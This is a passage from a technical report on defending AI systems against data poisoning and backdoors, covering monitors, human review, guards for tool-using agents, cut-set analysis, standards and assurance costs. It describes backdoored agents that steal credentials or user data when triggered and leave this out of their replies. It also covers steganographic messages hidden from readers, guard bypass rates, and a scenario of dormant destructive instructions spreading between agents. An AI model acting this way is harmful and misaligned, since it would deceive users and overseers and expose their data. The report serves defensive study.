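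A monitor should have its own labelled data and different pretrained weights from the model it checks, and should not learn from that model's outputs. Even that may not be enough for language models, because models from two companies could have the same backdoor if both companies trained on the same web archive.

### What a human reviewer gets to see

People often judge an agent by its own report, so a poisoned model can mislead them even though they don't learn from its training data. In Pallakonda and colleagues' experiment with credential-stealing agents, at least 99.6% of triggered requests set off the theft, and at the agents' standard settings, none of their replies mentioned it. The original model, given the same command and its result, mentioned it in over 90% of replies. The agents had learned to leave it out simply because the replies in the poisoned examples did.

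A user who reads every command is more likely to catch a malicious one, but 95–97% of the malicious commands came alongside the command the user had asked for. Pallakonda and colleagues also expect users to start approving commands without checking them once an agent has been right for long enough, but did not measure this.

Reading the agent's output carefully may not help either. Matsuoka cites an experiment in which models hid short secrets in text that human readers could hardly tell from normal writing. The intended recipient recovered the secrets with 87% accuracy, or over 97% with three versions of the text.

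Reviewers should work from a record made by the program that carries out the commands, and should have to approve only actions that could do serious harm. If an agent runs 400 commands a day and three of them are payments, a reviewer can realistically check each payment against an invoice that didn't come from the agent.

### Guards for agents that use tools

Guard software can inspect an agent's inputs, replies or actions, and this choice matters when the agent has a backdoor. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, fine-tuned three open-weight models to steal data when a request contained certain everyday words, such as "memory" and "care" for an assistant used by carers. The agent looked up the user's stored details and sent them to the attacker's server, disguised as a search request. The trigger worked more than 94% of the time. With triggers of two or more words,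 the agent stole data on at most 0.3% of ordinary requests.

Zhang and Pei tested two guard programs, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, together with seven rerankers, which sort search results by relevance and drop the weakest. All of them inspected only the text coming back from the search, so none could stop the stolen data from leaving. They could still have blocked the server's reply, which the attacker used to get more personal details from the user. When the attacker openly asked for those details in the reply, it got past the rerankers and NeMo Guardrails 40% of the time and past the rerankers and LLM Guard 27% of the time. When the attacker disguised the request as useful information, the figures rose to 87% and 81%.

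To stop the theft itself, Zhang and Pei recommend allowing outgoing requests only to approved addresses, checking what those requests contain, and letting no single process both read private memory and contact the outside world. They did not test these measures. Restricting addresses makes sense because an agent can't send data to a server it can't reach, but the approved list must exclude sites where anyone can post, since an attacker can collect stolen data there. Matsuoka reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 moved data through public paste sites and datasets they had created, and switched to another channel when one failed.

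Pallakonda and colleagues tested a guard that inspects actions. A small classifier first marks each command as safe, suspicious or critical. It was trained on 11,671 labelled commands that did not include the attack used in the test. A language model then reads the conversation around each critical command and decides whether the user's request justifies it. Among 10,007 commands, the guard caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. At that rate, an agent that issues 1,000 legitimate commands a day would have about 17 of them blocked. The guard added about half a second per command on average.

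The perfect detection rate came from an easy test. Every malicious command was the same upload to a storage location with "exfil" in its name, and a real attacker would choose something less obvious. The language model in the recommended version came from the same Qwen family as the agents. This did no harm in the test, because the researchers had added the backdoor by fine-tuning the agents, but a backdoor from Qwen's pretraining data might have affected both the agent and the guard. Using a small OpenAI model instead reduced false alarms to 0.67% but took about two seconds per command.

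### Controls that together block every path

A cut set is a set of controls that together block every path to a particular harm. It is minimal if removing any one control would reopen a path. Engineers can use cut sets to check whether their safeguards leave a path open even if each one works perfectly.

Matsuoka applies the idea to a scenario named Order 66, after the hidden command in *Star Wars*. Many copies of an agent carry a dormant instruction to destroy data, and a later message sets them all off. Six things must be true for this to cause lasting damage on a large scale:

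1. The harmful instruction is present.
2. It survives until the attacker needs it.
3. Something triggers it.
4. The agent has permission to act.
5. It can reach valuable data.
6. Nobody contains the damage or restores the data in time.

The attack also needs a way to affect many agents. The instruction may arrive inside a widely used model or add-on, or an attacker may plant it later in memory that the agents share. In either case, the attacker then has to send the trigger to many agents, unless one infected agent can pass the attack on to others.

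In one of Matsuoka's worked examples, a company's agents share memory, messages and passwords, have powerful tools, and have no separately protected backups. All three routes are open. The table shows the effect of adding various controls, assuming each works perfectly.

| Control | Arrives with the model | Planted later in shared memory | Spreads between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan every model and add-on | Blocked | Open | Open |
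| Filter trigger messages sent to many agents | Blocked | Blocked | Open |
| Scan and filter | Blocked | Blocked | Open |
| Filter, and isolate agents from one another | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Separate program refuses destructive commands | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Scanning doesn't catch instructions planted after the scan. Filtering outside messages doesn't stop an infected agent from writing to its neighbours, even when combined with a scan. Real filters would do worse than the table suggests, because if the trigger is a pair of everyday words like "memory" and "care", the company can't block it without blocking ordinary work.

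The separate program blocks all three routes because each requires the agent to have permission to act. The program itself must decide whether to allow an action, since a list of permissions that the model interprets would fail along with the model. Protected backups would also prevent lasting damage by making the sixth condition false, although the agents could still delete files and disrupt a day's work.

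A cut set covers only the paths on the list it was built from, and it doesn't estimate how likely any path is. Matsuoka found no public report, up to 5 August 2026, of an incident that followed the whole path from dormant instruction to large-scale destruction, but parts of that path have occurred. In July 2025, an attacker got an instruction to delete files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon's Q coding assistant, and the instruction failed only because of a syntax error. Later that year, a worm that spread through 796 software packages carried code to wipe users' home folders if its other functions failed, though it used ordinary code rather than a model.

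Like the mail company's sealed environment, the program that refuses destructive commands needs a second barrier behind it if the company cannot tolerate losing its data. Matsuoka's best-protected example blocks each path in at least two places, using signed releases, controls on what agents can write to memory, restricted permissions and backups that nobody can alter. The company should then check whether those controls depend on anything in common. If one administrator's password can both change the agents' permissions and delete the backups, an agent that finds the password can bypass both controls.

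## What laws, standards and buyers require, and who can supply the evidence

A company that assumes its model is poisoned and designs the rest of the system to cope still has to satisfy regulators and customers, who may want different evidence, such as a clean scan or a list of data sources. The company may also need facts about the model that only its supplier has.

### The EU AI Act and its draft standard

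Article 15 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems and explicitly mentions poisoning. Paragraph 5, available in full on the European Commission's AI Act help desk page *Article 15*, requires these systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks" on the training data or on pre-trained components. The Commission's short summary of the article mentions only prevention, the measure that developers of large models are least able to achieve.

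Paragraph 5 sets no poisoning budget and no permitted attack success rate. Its practical requirements depend on what counts as part of the AI system. If the mail company counts only the filter, anyone who knows the phrase "heron survey, second draft" can alter the system's output, so the system is not resilient. If the company also counts the sealed environment, the attacker can still change the filter's answer but can't run code. A strict regulator might object that the filter's answers are also outputs of the system.

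Paragraph 4 covers errors and faults and allows redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine learning researchers usually study accidental and deliberate disturbances together. The Act puts them in separate paragraphs. Paragraph 5 doesn't mention redundancy, but a provider can reasonably argue that redundancy should also count as a defence against attacks. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is also too narrow, because an employee with legitimate write access can poison the data.

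Article 15 does not apply yet. Cooley (2026), a law firm, reports that an amending law in July 2026 extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I. An ordinary mail filter is in neither group, and the Act leaves cars mainly to their own approval rules, so neither the mail company nor the car maker would have to comply with Article 15 directly.

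The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard to support paragraph 5, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026). They released the draft for comment in May 2026 and listed publication for January 2027. If the EU's Official Journal later cites the standard, regulators will presume that a product made to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

The draft groups its measures against data poisoning under the Act's five verbs. It defines a control as a measure that limits, contains or manages the consequences of an attack, which would cover both the mail company's sealed environment and the car maker's map. It also has clauses on testing resistance to poisoning and on acceptance criteria. A provider that can't reasonably use a technique may substitute another if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. This should help developers who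 train on web text and can't rule out poisoning.

The draft's definition of risk is harder to apply. CEN-CENELEC defines risk as a combination of the size of a loss and the probability of the incident, and Braband argued that nobody can defend such a probability for a targeted attack. A provider can partly avoid this problem by assuming the model has been poisoned and assessing how well the other safeguards would hold.

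### The ETSI standard and British advice

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a European standard that the standards body ETSI adopted in December 2025. ETSI gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it too. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

ETSI warns that discovery of poisoned data "is likely to occur after training (if at all)". It therefore requires developers to document where they got public training data, how they obtained it and how the model uses it. It also recommends recording the address of each scraped page and the time of collection. These records help only after someone has reported a possible attack. For example, if a domain is reported to have changed hands in March, the developer can check whether it copied its pages before or after the change.

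Another provision requires developers and operators to design AI systems to withstand "adversarial AI attacks", which ETSI defines to include poisoning. No developer of a large model could show that the model itself meets this requirement, but a developer might be able to show that a system built around the model does. Two other requirements support this system-level approach. The same provision requires the design to withstand the AI system's failure, and a later one limits the AI system's permissions on other systems to those it needs for its function.

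The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives advice but sets no requirements. Its *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) advises developers to get their data from trusted sources or, if they can't, to consider synthetic data or a smaller dataset. It mentions clustering, pruning and trigger reconstruction as remedies for poisoned data, but only "as a last resort", because most of the testing had been academic. It also suggests using conventional components to limit how the model can affect the rest of the system, though it says this may reduce the benefit of having a model.

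The NCSC's *Machine learning principles*, updated in May 2024 according to DataGuidance's *UK* (2024), requires designers to consider how the wider system would be affected if the model's error rate suddenly rose or the model stopped working as intended. The NCSC adds that designers can't rely on the model to report its own errors. A backdoor might leave the overall error rate almost unchanged, though, so the mail company should also ask what happens if the filter is wrong only about the attacker's messages. In a separate article, the NCSC says the main reason to design the whole system with security in mind is that poisoning can be extremely difficult to detect, but "no model exists in isolation".

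### Aviation and medical devices

In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to identify the security risks introduced by AI that could affect safety, reduce those risks, and verify that their controls work.

The aviation industry's own standard has taken longer. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has worked on machine learning since 2019. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, August 2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publishing the committee's guidelines on development and assurance. EUROCAE plans to cover information security in a separate report, with a target of 31 December 2026. Aircraft makers may therefore find little about poisoning in the main standard. The FAA's rule that no single failure may be catastrophic already gives them a reason not to depend on one learned component.

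Since 2023, US law has required makers of internet-connected medical devices to have processes that provide reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a list of software components. The list need not include any information about a model's training data. In draft guidance on AI-enabled devices published in January 2025, the FDA named data poisoning as a threat and asked manufacturers to explain their security controls and testing.

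| Text | Status | What it asks for | Kind of requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Resilience to outside attackers, with measures against poisoning where appropriate | System-level result; data controls where appropriate |
| CEN-CENELEC | Draft of May 2026 | Measures under five headings, tests of resistance and reasons for any substitute | Data controls; model tests; limits on consequences; documented judgement |
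| ETSI | Standard since December 2025 | Records of public data, a design that withstands attacks and warnings about unresolved threats | Data controls; system-level result; documented judgement |
| NCSC | Advice, updated in May 2024 | Trusted data and a plan for the model's failure | Data controls; system-level analysis |
| EASA concept paper | Guidance from 2024 | Identification and reduction of AI security risks that affect safety | Documented judgement; checks on controls |
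| FDA draft guidance | Issued as a draft in January 2025 | An explanation of controls and testing | Documented judgement |

None of the finished texts limits the number of poisoned examples, requires a certificate, or directs a company to assume that an attacker chooses every answer the model gives. The fourth view is compatible with all of them, but a company could comply with most by keeping good records and writing a plausible risk assessment.

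A buyer can ask for more, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) intends its supply-chain guidance to shape what customers ask and require of vendors. The mail company's customers could write into the contract its ban on running code from outside messages. They could then ask for the results of attempts to break out of the sealed environment, which are more useful to them than a promise that the filter is clean.

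### What the supplier knows and what the integrator knows

The developer of a general-purpose model usually doesn't know what customers will do with it. One customer might use it to sort mail and another to run commands on a server, so the developer can't say which wrong answers would be dangerous. The integrator, the company that builds the model into a product, knows what could go wrong but usually can't see the training data.

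The system-level method avoids much of this difficulty, because an integrator can assume the model will produce the worst possible output without knowing anything about the training data. But the integrator still needs the supplier's help to judge whether two safeguards are independent. If the mail company wants to use a second model as a monitor, it has to find out whether both models were trained on the same web archive, or one was trained on the other's answers.

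ISO 26262 lets a supplier develop a car part without knowing the final vehicle, and calls such a part a *safety element out of context*. The supplier writes down its assumptions about the vehicle, including the safety requirements the part will have to meet, and develops the part to meet those requirements. The car maker later checks each assumption against the real car. If one is false, someone has to change the part or the car and work out what else the change affects.

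The supplier of the sign-reading model could assume, for example, that another part always keeps the car within the speed limit. The design with the map satisfies this assumption, but a car whose controller acts directly on the model's output doesn't, even if the model is made more accurate.

A supplier of a general-purpose model can't list every use, but it can set conditions that apply to many of them:

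- The integrator assumes that an attacker can choose the model's output on some inputs.
- A check outside the model approves any action that nobody can undo.
- That check doesn't use the same pretrained weights or learn from the model's answers.
- The integrator reports suspicious behaviour that it can reproduce.

These conditions are useful only if the integrator rechecks them whenever the product changes, for example when the mail company lets its filter delete messages.

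The supplier should also hand over the documents below. Each is evidence on a different question, and none shows that the model has no backdoor.

| Document | What the integrator can do with it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance record with sources and dates | Check whether a reported attack could have reached the model; compare the sources of two models | Whether the sources were clean |
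| Hash and signature | Confirm that the file is the one the supplier released | Whether the supplier's file was already poisoned |
| Certificate with its poisoning budget | Compare the budget with the number of examples an attacker could add | Whether poison entered at a stage the certificate doesn't cover |
| Scan report with the scanner's version and its detection rate on planted backdoors | Reject a model that fails; repeat the scan | Whether an attacker designed a backdoor to evade the scanner |
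| Known limits and assumptions about use | Decide what the model may do and what must check it | Which dangerous uses the supplier overlooked |

The ETSI standard already requires some of this. Developers must release hashes for the model components they supply and tell system operators about any security threat they can't resolve. Operators must pass the warning on to users. Poisoning is clearly such a threat for a model trained on web text, but a supplier could comply with one boilerplate sentence saying the data may be poisoned. ETSI recommends describing the risk, its possible effects and what the operator should do. A useful warning would also report which attacks the supplier tried on copies of the model, how much poisoned data each attack needed and how often it worked.

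An integrator can't always get good documentation, especially for a free downloadable model. ETSI allows operators to use a poorly documented model if they can justify the choice, assess the risk and add mitigating controls. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give integrators information about the type and origin of the training data, but it exempts many open-source models. A company that builds on an exempt model may get no provenance record.

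These documents can help attackers, as a published assurance case can. The NCSC warns that published details about training data and model design make attacks easier to develop. For instance, an attacker who knows a product's base model can practise on a copy of it. Suppliers could share the detailed record only with customers and auditors, and publish a shorter list of sources.

The documents also go out of date when the supplier changes the model. ETSI recommends treating a major update as a new model and testing it again, and letting operators try changes in advance. If the mail company rents a model that its supplier updates every month, it would need 12 new sets of evidence a year to keep relying on it. If it relies on the sealed environment instead, it mainly has to check that each update hasn't given the model new permissions.

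### Whether practitioners assess poisoning

Surveys suggest that many companies are poorly prepared for this. In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed people at 28 organisations. Twenty-five said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems, although the 28 named poisoning more often than any other attack as the one that would affect them most.

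The NCSC also reports that many practitioners don't know the weaknesses of their algorithms or can't assess them. It links to *Why Do So?* by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), which surveyed 139 people working with machine learning in industry. The number of defences a company used depended on whether it had encountered threats or expected to become a target. These are poor guides to how much protection a company needs against backdoors, because it may never notice that its model has one.

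Both surveys predate the widespread use of language models in business, and practice may have improved since. Mitra and colleagues examined more recent public summaries of medical devices, and most still lacked an adequate account of security risks. The manufacturers may have assessed those risks anyway, but a hospital choosing between devices would have no way to tell.

The low starting point affects which requirements are realistic. A company without security specialists can keep a list of data sources and remove permissions a model doesn't need, but it will probably have to hire someone to plant test backdoors or look for ways around a sealed environment. ETSI recommends independent security testers with relevant skills. A small company might need them only for the few parts its objectives depend on.

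### What strong assurance costs

Cox's figure of 20 to 30 times the cost of ordinary software is the top of a range, not an average, since Cox writes that "some estimates" put the cost "as high as" that. The only reference given is a 2011 paper by Zoughbi, Briand and Labiche about a notation for recording safety information in software diagrams. That paper isn't about cost, so the figure probably comes from somewhere else. The figure also applies to software written under DO-178B, the edition of the aviation standard that DO-178C replaced in 2012, and doesn't measure the cost of assuring a learned model.

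A better-documented case is seL4, the core (or kernel) of an operating system, which keeps programs separate from one another. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved mathematically that its 8,700 lines of C code do what their specification requires. Designing and writing the code took about 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. Nearly half of the proof work went into reusable tools and methods. The researchers estimated that a similar kernel would take eight person-years in total, about four times the work of writing it.

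seL4 does the same kind of job as the mail company's sealed environment, and its small size made the proof possible. This supports the fourth view's preference for simple guards. However, seL4 was one project by leading specialists, so its cost may not be typical, and a mathematical proof is not the same as certification under an aviation standard.

Suppose the mail system's software would cost €1 million to develop in the ordinary way, including €50,000 for the sealed environment. If strong assurance costs 30 times as much, applying it only to the sealed environment brings the total to €2.45 million, while applying it to all the software brings the total to €30 million. If it costs ten times as much, the totals are €1.45 million and €10 million.

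| Cost multiple for strong assurance | Sealed environment only | All the software |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | €1.45 million | €10 million |
| 30 | €2.45 million | €30 million |

The real saving would be smaller, because the company must also pay to analyse the whole system, test the separation between its parts and repeat the tests as attackers find new flaws. It could save money by buying a sealed environment that the supplier has already tested for many customers, as long as its use fits the supplier's assumptions.

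Cox warns that expensive requirements introduced too quickly could encourage companies to get around them. For example, the mail company might call the sealed environment a convenience feature to avoid paying for a higher assurance level, so an auditor should check how the company set the level.

The calculation also holds only if the guard is a small part of the system. If a self-driving car needs a second learned model to check the first, spending 30 times as much on the second won't show that it has no backdoor. The manufacturer would do better to spend the money on limiting where and how fast the car can drive, if the car would still be useful within those limits.
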